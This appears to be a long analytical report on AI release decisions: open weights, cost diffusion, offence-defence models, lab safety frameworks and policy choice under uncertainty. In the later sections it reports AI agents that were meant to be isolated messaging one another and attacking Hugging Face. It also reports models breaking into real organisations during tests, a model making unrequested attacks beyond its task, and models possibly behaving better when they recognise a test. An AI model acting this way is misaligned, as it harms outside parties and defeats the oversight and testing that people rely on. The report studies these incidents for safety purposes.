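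A developer can also choose whom to serve first. Two companies may both eventually sell a model to everyone, but if one gives it to software vendors six months before the general release, those vendors have that time to fix the flaws they find with it.

### Misuse, scrutiny and defence

Wider access lowers security when it reaches people who want to do harm and could not have built the model themselves. It can also raise security by letting outside researchers examine a published model in ways that a developer may not permit on its own servers. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to a model's parameters. If training had given a model a secret loyalty, as in the AuditBench experiment, many more people could look for it. Wider access also helps defenders such as hospitals, which can run an open model on their own machines to check their software without sending confidential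 data to another company.

Misuse of an open model can start on the day of release, but scrutiny helps only after someone finds a fault, someone else corrects it, and the people who hold copies replace them. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once.

### Cheaper computing spreads a capability and moves the frontier

Even if no developer published its parameters, capabilities would spread, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance p as

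p = f(g(i)),

where i is the money spent on computing, g turns money into computing operations, and f turns operations into performance. Better chips improve g and better algorithms improve f. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5.

Each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys more performance, so those with the largest budgets reach levels that nobody has reached before (the *performance effect*).

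Suppose training costs fall tenfold every two years, which is a little slower than the combined trends for chips and image recognition that Pilz and colleagues cite. A model with some dangerous capability would cost $1 billion to train today, and three organisations have fixed budgets:

| Year | Cost of the capability | Lab with $100 million | Company with $10 million | Research group with $1 million |
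|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | No | No | No |
| 2 | $100 million | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | $10 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | $1 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the company reaches the capability in year 4, the lab is still ahead, because its $100 million now buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that the time before others get them is a critical period for preparing.

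The lab's lead can shrink or grow for other reasons. It shrinks when performance on a task approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve them much. The lead grows when the lab raises its spending faster than others do or keeps its best algorithms secret. When success depends only on beating an opponent, as in financial trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot.

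Publishing a model's parameters removes the wait. If the lab published its model in year 2, the research group would have the capability four years early, because running a model costs far less than training it. The hardware barrier is also short-lived. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

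The access effect also limits what restraint by a few developers can achieve. Even if a leading lab found that a model was uncontrollable and refused to use it, the cost of building a similar one would keep falling. Pilz and colleagues think that a joint pause by developers probably works only while few have the capability.

### When more effort helps attackers first

Large investors could use their lead to defend everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Whether this works depends partly on how much effort both sides are already making, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show with a simple model. It runs like this:

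1. A piece of software has a fixed number of unknown flaws, N. Attackers search for them to use them, and defenders search for them to fix them.
2. Each side finds flaws at random. When both search little, they seldom find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they find.
3. As both search harder, attackers at first find more flaws that defenders have missed.
4. Eventually defenders have found most of the flaws, so most of what attackers find no longer works.
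5. When defenders have found everything, attackers have nothing left to use.

If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, neither more than N, the expected number that attackers can use is

A × (N − D) / N.

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 60 | 24 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

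Opening a flaw-finding model to everyone can either help or hurt. If it raises the number of flaws that attackers and defenders each find from 10 to 20, attackers gain 7 usable flaws. If it raises the number from 60 to 90, attackers lose 15. In the Kestrel example, open access was harmful whether or not defenders were prepared, but more harmful when they weren't. Here the interaction is strong enough to change whether open access is harmful or beneficial.

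The order of access also matters. If defenders use the model first and find 90 flaws before attackers find 50, attackers can use only 5 of those 50. If each side finds 50 at the same time, attackers can use 25.

The pattern does not hold in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for it: defenders can close any single opening with enough effort, they can close all openings with enough investment, attackers can find gaps at lower levels of investment, and an attack fails overall if it fails at every opening.

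Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors interfere with one another. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops 80 per cent of them. If all the rest hit, ten missiles cause 2 hits and a hundred cause 20, so the attacker gains when both sides scale up. Pilz and colleagues worry that biotechnology may also favour attackers, since a better model may not help find a cure for a disease that a weaker model helped create.

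Even for software, the model favours defenders in one respect, because it treats a flaw as harmless once they have found it. In practice, users stay vulnerable until they install the fix, and the published fix can show attackers where to look. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Faster searching therefore helps defenders much less if updates remain slow. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers add them. However, if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders.

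Some writers doubt that a technology has a built-in balance between attack and defence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that a technology's effects depend largely on strategy and geopolitics, and that even a defensive weapon such as an anti-missile system can be destabilising. It makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology. Others take comfort from history because death rates in conflict show no apparent long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For instance, few people may die even when attacking is easy, if nobody wants to attack.

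### The time defenders have

Suppose defenders get a new capability through a closed model at month 0 and need six months to prepare for its misuse. If an equivalent open-weight model appears at month 4, they are exposed for two months. If it appears at month 18, they are never exposed. In general,

exposed period = preparation time − head start, or zero if that is negative.

| Preparation time | Head start of 4 months | Head start of 7 months | Head start of 18 months |
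|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 24 months | 20 | 17 | 6 |

Shortening preparation by two months protects defenders as much as getting the model two months earlier. A government that can't delay the open model can still shorten the exposure by speeding up repairs. The head start also differs between defenders. If a hospital gets the closed model at month 3 and the open one appears at month 4, the hospital has a one-month head start. If it needs six months to prepare after getting the closed model, it is exposed for five months.

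Planning for an average date is risky here too. If someone needs six months to prepare and the open model is equally likely to appear at month 4 or month 18, the average is month 11, but there is a 50 per cent chance that they will be exposed for two months.

The formula assumes that attackers can do nothing until the open model appears. If they steal the closed model or get around its safeguards, the exposure starts earlier. The formula also assumes that preparation gives no protection until it is complete, but a half-finished programme of repairs stops some attacks.

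### How far open models lag

Researchers usually measure the lag between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, warns that this lag differs from the gap between the open model and today's best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general capability, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

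The main estimates measure different things:

| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average of leading open models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
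| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking skill | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The long attack has 32 steps across a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so a model that finishes the attack couldn't necessarily do the same to a well-guarded company. AISI has only a few such simulations, so it considers the long attack weaker evidence. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

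Epoch AI's October 2026 figure is the newest, but it comes from a different test and a different model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. A wider gap would not be surprising, though. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking skill that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 matched only part of that progress. It reached step 17 of the long attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models managed about half the time. These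 results are preliminary. An average lag also doesn't show that an open model may succeed occasionally long before it succeeds reliably, and an attacker may need only one success.

The measured lag of open models could depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months might be nearer eight. The private figures may be too high, however, because private testers often use outside hosting companies that may degrade an open model's performance. AISI also thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open models. Given this uncertainty, a planner who needs a head start of at least six months can't rely on having one.

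### The same lag when progress is faster

A lag in months says little about how much capability becomes available to everyone when an open model catches up. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that technique. Over four months, that is about 4.7 points instead of 2. Defenders with the same four months have to prepare for more than twice as large a change. (The average gap that Epoch AI measured in May 2026 was larger still, at 8 points, perhaps because new models raise the frontier in jumps.)

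Dangerous capabilities may also arrive more often. Suppose one appears every four months, each reaches open models four months later, and defenders need six months to prepare for each. Defenders are then exposed from month 4 to 6, from month 8 to 10 and so on, which is half the time. If a new capability appears every two months instead, with the same lag and preparation time, they are exposed continuously from month 4. This assumes that defenders can prepare for several capabilities at once. If they have to prepare for one at a time, they fall further behind with each new capability.

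Faster progress helps defenders in one way, by putting the closed models they use further ahead of the models attackers can download. Pilz and colleagues think this gap helps determine whether defence with AI works at all. It mainly benefits defenders who can act quickly on what a model finds. A large software company might let AI repair its code overnight, but a water company that replaces its control systems every ten years gains little from a better list of their flaws.

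### The dispute over open weights

Critics of open release say it can't be undone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that once people have downloaded a model's weights, no lab can enforce a guardrail. The developer also can't take the model back if it proves more dangerous than expected. This is a good argument for waiting while there is more to learn about the model's dangers, since the developer can still publish later. The argument weakens if a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, because waiting then changes little.

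Supporters of open models worry that if nobody publishes their models, a few companies will decide who may use the most powerful systems, at what price and for what. Pilz and colleagues describe how leading companies can keep their dominant position even after losing their technical lead, for example by building AI into products that customers find hard to leave. Open models give those customers an alternative.

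The same concentration helps oversight, because a government can inspect five companies with huge data centres much more easily than thousands of people with copies of a model. Pilz and colleagues recommend overseeing the large investors for that reason, though they expect this to address the worst risks only for a time. People who mainly fear misuse by many small groups will therefore see concentration as an advantage, while people who mainly fear abuse by a few powerful ones will see it as a danger, and more measurements of the lag won't settle that disagreement.

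Most countries worry about depending on foreign suppliers. If a hospital system relies on a closed model from abroad, the company or its government could change the terms, raise the price or switch it off. Providers can't change or withdraw open models once they are in use, which AISI counts as a benefit. But a downloaded copy stops improving, and a country that wants the next model still needs someone to build it. Chinese companies make GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, so a European ministry that switches to them from American models would rely on Chinese companies instead, though it would still have a working model if relations broke down.

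*Structured access* is a compromise in which developers give the parameters of their best models only to vetted researchers. It preserves much of the outside scrutiny and avoids an irreversible release. It does little to reduce concentration or dependence, because the developer still chooses who gets access.

Much of the dispute over release could be narrower than its participants suggest. A model that translates documents well has many uses and adds little danger. Releasing a model that finds software flaws looks better once defenders have fixed most of the flaws it can find. Defenders may never be ready for a model that makes a biological attack much easier.

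### Adapting to what will spread

If a capability will reach everyone within a year or so, controlling access mainly delays its spread, and the value of the delay depends on how people use the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle for using it. Society identifies and assesses the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens, works out possible responses, then carries them out and measures whether they help. The paper calls a society *resilient* if it is good at completing this cycle.

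For a model like Kestrel, the cycle could begin with tests that show which hospital systems the model can break into. A health ministry could then compare replacing those systems, isolating them from the internet and paying for faster updates. After choosing, it would measure how many hospitals are still vulnerable a month later and start again with the next model. The time the whole cycle takes is the preparation time in the formula for exposure. A ministry that has practised might need four months, while one that hasn't might need twelve.

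Bernardi and colleagues think the cycle is especially hard to complete for AI, because the technology changes quickly, its effects may be very large, and its use sometimes causes harm indirectly. For example, it is fairly clear which systems a hacking tool threatens, but much harder to predict how persuasive text that costs little to produce will affect an election or people's trust in one another, and therefore to know what to repair.

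Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker has. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who has the knowledge but still needs the materials. Defences can also have drawbacks. Protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring their private messages, and a security system that acts on its own in a sensitive network could do damage.

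Adaptation helps least against capabilities that favour attackers no matter how much defenders spend, and against models that nobody can control. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict them before they spread, because the access effect makes restrictions harder to enforce every year.

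## How release decisions depend on circumstances outside the model

Developers also have to judge how ready society is and what their rivals will do, because some of their release rules depend on these judgments. The leading AI companies publish *safety frameworks*, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. Under these frameworks, the same test result can lead to different decisions depending on who will use the model, what competitors have released and how far ahead the developer is.

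### Circumstances in the written rules

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, at least five circumstances affect what the company requires of itself or recommends to the industry:

| Circumstance | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Users' skill and money | Separate thresholds apply to helping people with basic scientific training make known weapons and to helping well-funded teams make new ones |
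| Other companies' models | If AI risk is high across the industry, Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to it |
| Adoption | Rules on models with unintended goals apply once people rely heavily on a system and give it access to sensitive assets |
| Cooperation | Developers under a common safety regime need not guard their models against one another |
| Anthropic's lead and its rivals' safeguards | These decide whether Anthropic promises to delay a model |

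A model crosses the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have had to recruit. The comparison is with a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not get harder to cross as rival models improve.

A model's marginal risk depends on which other models are available at the time. If a rival already sells a model that can replace the specialist, Anthropic's model would still cross the threshold, but its marginal risk would be small. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report that justifies the decision.

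Even the threshold for automated AI research depends on outside conditions such as the supply of chips. A model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. The other route is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the rate expected without much help from AI and the best sustained rate before AI helped. Suppose that best rate was a ninefold yearly increase in effective computing power, which combines more computing with better algorithms. Doubling it would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. Now suppose a chip shortage would limit people alone to a threefold yearly increase, and AI restores it to ninefold. AI has doubled the expected rate, but overall progress is no faster than before, so the company would not consider the threshold crossed. With plentiful chips, the same amount of help from AI might cross it.

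When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

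Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism within days. The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework as a whole is not much of a commitment and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to "Critical" capabilities, the highest level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

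Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised that September. The company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, arguing that they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a pause in response to dangerous capabilities. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, no longer contained this promise.

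Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this had not yet happened, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

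*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive is most dangerous when the evidence is unclear, as it was two weeks before the policy changed. Anthropic (2026) had then determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

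In place of the general promise, Anthropic made three narrower ones. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has or will soon have such a model and no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
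| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, with no promise to delay |
| Anything else | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

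The last row includes a close race with one careless rival, where the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners. It also includes every case where the evidence about rivals is too weak. Anthropic therefore promises to delay only when that would do little harm to its competitive position, and otherwise keeps its freedom to decide.

Good evidence about rivals may be hard to get, partly because they are competing. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence in METR's November 2026 study of its research speed because the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If every developer treats its safety evidence the same way, none will have strong evidence that the others are safe, and the second promise will never apply.

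### When two developers cite each other

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two labs from the race models, each have a system ready to deploy. Alder's has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Birch's has a 20 per cent chance, and the two risks are independent. If both labs go ahead, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24 per cent. If only Alder pauses, it falls to 20 per cent.

Anthropic's argument adds that Birch might become more dangerous without Alder. Suppose Birch relies on Alder's safety research and would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without it. Alder's pause then raises the total risk from 24 to 30 per cent. In general, if a is Alder's risk and b is Birch's, a pause by Alder alone raises the total risk only if it increases Birch's risk by more than

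a × (1 − b),

which here is 4 percentage points. A developer that uses this argument is therefore claiming that its presence makes its rivals safer by more than its own systems add. The more dangerous its own systems are, the harder that is to believe.

The evidence for such an influence is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. But Anthropic has also commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of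 complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Amodei is right about this, a developer could slow down a little without losing its influence, and the argument against pausing unilaterally is much weaker.

Competitor clauses for safeguards have a different problem. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each block 90 per cent of attempts at misuse, and attackers always find the weaker model. Birch, in a hurry, lets its safeguards slip to 80 per cent:

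| Alder blocks | Birch blocks | Successful attempts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 |
| 90% | 80% | 20 |
| 81% | 80% | 20 |
| 81% | 90% | 19 |

After Birch's slip, Alder can cut its safeguards to 81 per cent without increasing the harm, because all the attackers are using Birch's model. Alder could meet all four of OpenAI's conditions by confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the cut, showing that the cut does not raise the total risk, and remaining more protective than Birch.

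Alder's cut causes harm later by removing Birch's reason to improve. Before the cut, Birch could have halved the harm by going back to 90 per cent. Now going back would only reduce successful attempts from 20 to 19, so Birch can truthfully say that stronger safeguards would achieve almost nothing while Alder's are so weak. Each company's marginal-risk analysis is correct, but together their decisions keep the harm doubled.

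The condition that a company must stay more protective than its rival keeps safeguards from falling below the level of the least careful developer. If both companies follow it, neither can undercut the other. But if a third company had safeguards of 50 per cent, they could both drop to 51.

Alder could avoid trapping Birch by promising to restore its own safeguards as soon as Birch does. If Birch then returned to 90 per cent, the harm would again fall from 20 to 10. Anthropic similarly promises to match careful rivals on highly capable models, but only once every competitor with such a model is careful.

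The example also depends on attackers switching freely. If half of them use whichever model they already have, split equally between the two companies, Alder's cut increases successful attempts from 17.5 to almost 20. A company that wants to use a competitor clause should therefore have to show that the people it worries about can and do switch. Switching is more plausible for criminals choosing between two similar paid services than for an employee who can only use the model her company has bought.

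### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Touzet and colleagues note that the code explicitly calls on signatories to model these risks. In outline, a provider has to:

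1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios of how they could lead to harm.
2. Test the model, and gather information from outside it, such as incident records, forecasts and expert opinion.
3. Model the scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.
5. Monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and update the assessment if something undermines it.

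Providers consider the risk context in the first and last steps. A provider of a model like Kestrel would have to describe how someone might use the model against a hospital, and reassess that description if a serious incident showed it was wrong. But each provider writes its own scenarios and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

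The code also encourages companies to keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their own policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework, with no binding rules on models it uses only internally. A model that helps to build its successor would do much of its work internally, so a rule that starts at release might not cover that work.

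### Releases and pauses in 2026

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, after a large increase in the model's hacking skill. The restriction was useful because nobody could download an equivalent model. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open model, it had matched only part of that improvement. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the choices that cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

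In June, Anthropic sold one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. This is a real case of one model in two sets of circumstances, like the invented Kestrel example. According to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model did not cross its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The company had revised that threshold two weeks earlier to fit the threat it had in mind more closely, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the old wording would have led to the same verdict.

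OpenAI made a similar distinction between users in September. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen these restrictions over time, so the permitted uses could change even if the model stays the same.

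The company treated the next version differently. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. As with Kestrel's hidden back doors, vetting users would not have solved this problem.

By November, Anthropic's new promises were close to applying for the first time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model probably did not meet the threshold. METR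 had reviewed the private version of an August report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just short of double.

The declaration fits GovAI's point about incentives, because it came after Anthropic had removed the automatic pause, which would have been a strong reason not to make it. But the evidence of acceleration had also become stronger, so the timing doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

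Under Anthropic's written rules, the threshold probably did not require a delay. The first promise applies only if no competitor will soon have such a model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence of a lead. The second promise would need strong evidence that all those rivals had contained the risk.

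On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do.

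Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A voluntary pause can reduce risk as much as a required one while it lasts. But competitors can't rely on a pause that the company may end at any time, so it is less useful for getting them to slow down too. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. With a legal requirement, companies could also no longer use a competitor's weaker safeguards as an excuse.

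### Tests that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

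These tests were safe only if whatever a model did stayed inside the test, as the testers assumed it would. When that assumption proved false, the test was in effect a deployment, exposing outsiders to a model that nobody had approved for release. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a failure of isolation can expose the public to a more dangerous version than the one the company intends to sell.

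Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin criticized the letter, and the company later retreated from it. Both the set-up and the model contributed to the incidents. A correct set-up would have contained the attacks, and a model that kept to its task might have caused no harm even with access to the outside world. Correcting the set-up removes one cause but doesn't show what the same model would do if a customer made a similar mistake. Customers will make such mistakes more often than specialist testers.

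The incidents also made evidence harder to collect. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external tests of hacking skill and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Stopping the tests protected outsiders, but the company also learned less about the danger it was trying to control.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that a whole safety assessment can become invalid when one of its assumptions fails, and that assessors often don't write their assumptions down. The paper adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight in which assessors trace each path from a hazard to a harm, record the assumptions along it, and estimate likelihood in broad bands such as orders of magnitude. "The test network cannot reach the internet" would be one line in such a record, and someone would then have to check whether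 it was true.

### What a test before release can establish

A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry it out under those conditions. A failed attack proves much less, because the model might succeed with a more skilled user, a better tool or a larger budget. Tests are also useful for comparing models. AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

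That is good evidence that the newer model goes beyond its instructions more often in this setting. It also gives some idea of what might happen if thieves copied the model or users got around the filters. But the 29.2 per cent figure does not measure how often the public version will attack anyone, because its filters are on and people mostly give it other tasks.

Even a perfect record leaves room for harm. If a model behaves well in n independent test runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about

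3 / n,

as long as real use resembles the tests. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. A million uses a day would then produce up to 3,000 failures a day. Independence matters as well. Twelve hundred agents that can message one another are not 1,200 separate trials, since one agent's discovery can change what all the others do.

Some abilities appear only after release, when people connect a model to new tools or run it alongside other AI systems. Touzet and colleagues add that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. Developers also cannot reliably extrapolate from one model to the next. Anthropic once required a safety margin between a tested model and a dangerous threshold, large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. It dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because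 the science of testing was too immature to show how large it should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists as a limitation of its safety argument the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

The same report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic company networks, live services and long tasks, but a test connected to the outside world is harder to isolate. A fully simulated network avoids that danger, though a capable model may be more likely to recognise the network as fake.

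Testers can still learn something about later circumstances by varying the test conditions. For Kestrel, they could measure how much damage an unskilled user and an expert could each do, with the filters on and off, against updated and outdated hospital software. Comparing the eight results would show whether access and preparedness interact, which a single score cannot. The tests would not show which combination will apply a year later, because that depends on whether hospitals install updates, whether anyone steals the model and what other companies release.

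## Choosing policies that work across several futures

Governments and developers have to write release rules before they know how well hospitals will defend themselves or what other companies will publish. They can still compare how each rule would perform under several combinations of these conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than to choose a single date to plan around.

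### A decision table

Suppose a government is choosing one rule for all models like Kestrel. To keep the problem small, it varies only AI capability and how well defenders have prepared, which gives four configurations:

- A: modest capability, defenders prepared
- B: modest capability, defenders unprepared
- C: high capability, defenders prepared
- D: high capability, defenders unprepared

Under open release, anyone can download the models. Under staged release, defenders get them first and everyone else gets a monitored service later. Under restricted access, only vetted security teams ever use them. The invented payoffs below are benefits minus harms, compared with today:

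| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | 2 | 6 | −20 |
| Staged release | 8 | 5 | 8 | −4 |
| Restricted access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

A government that considers A the most likely future and plans for nothing else will choose open release. Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned against this kind of planning in April 2026. According to News Ghana, he advised governments not to commit economic policy to one view of AI's capability or how fast it will spread, because gradual and rapid adoption could require very different labour, monetary and fiscal policies.

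A very cautious government might compare only the worst payoffs, which are −20, −4 and 0. It would choose restricted access.

A third rule uses *regret*, the difference between a policy's score in a configuration and the score of the best available policy there. In A, for example, restricted access scores 3 and open release, the best policy, scores 10, so restricted access has a regret of 7.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
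|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged release | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Restricted access | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the highest average payoff if all four configurations get equal weight, at 4.25 compared with 3 for restricted access and −0.5 for open release.

So three sensible-looking rules lead to three different policies when applied to the same twelve numbers. Choosing a rule means judging how much to give up in good futures for protection in bad ones.

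Probabilities would help, but they need not be precise. Suppose only A and D are possible and D has probability p. The expected payoffs are then

open release: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p,

staged release: 8(1 − p) − 4p = 8 − 12p,

restricted access: 3(1 − p) + 0p = 3 − 3p.

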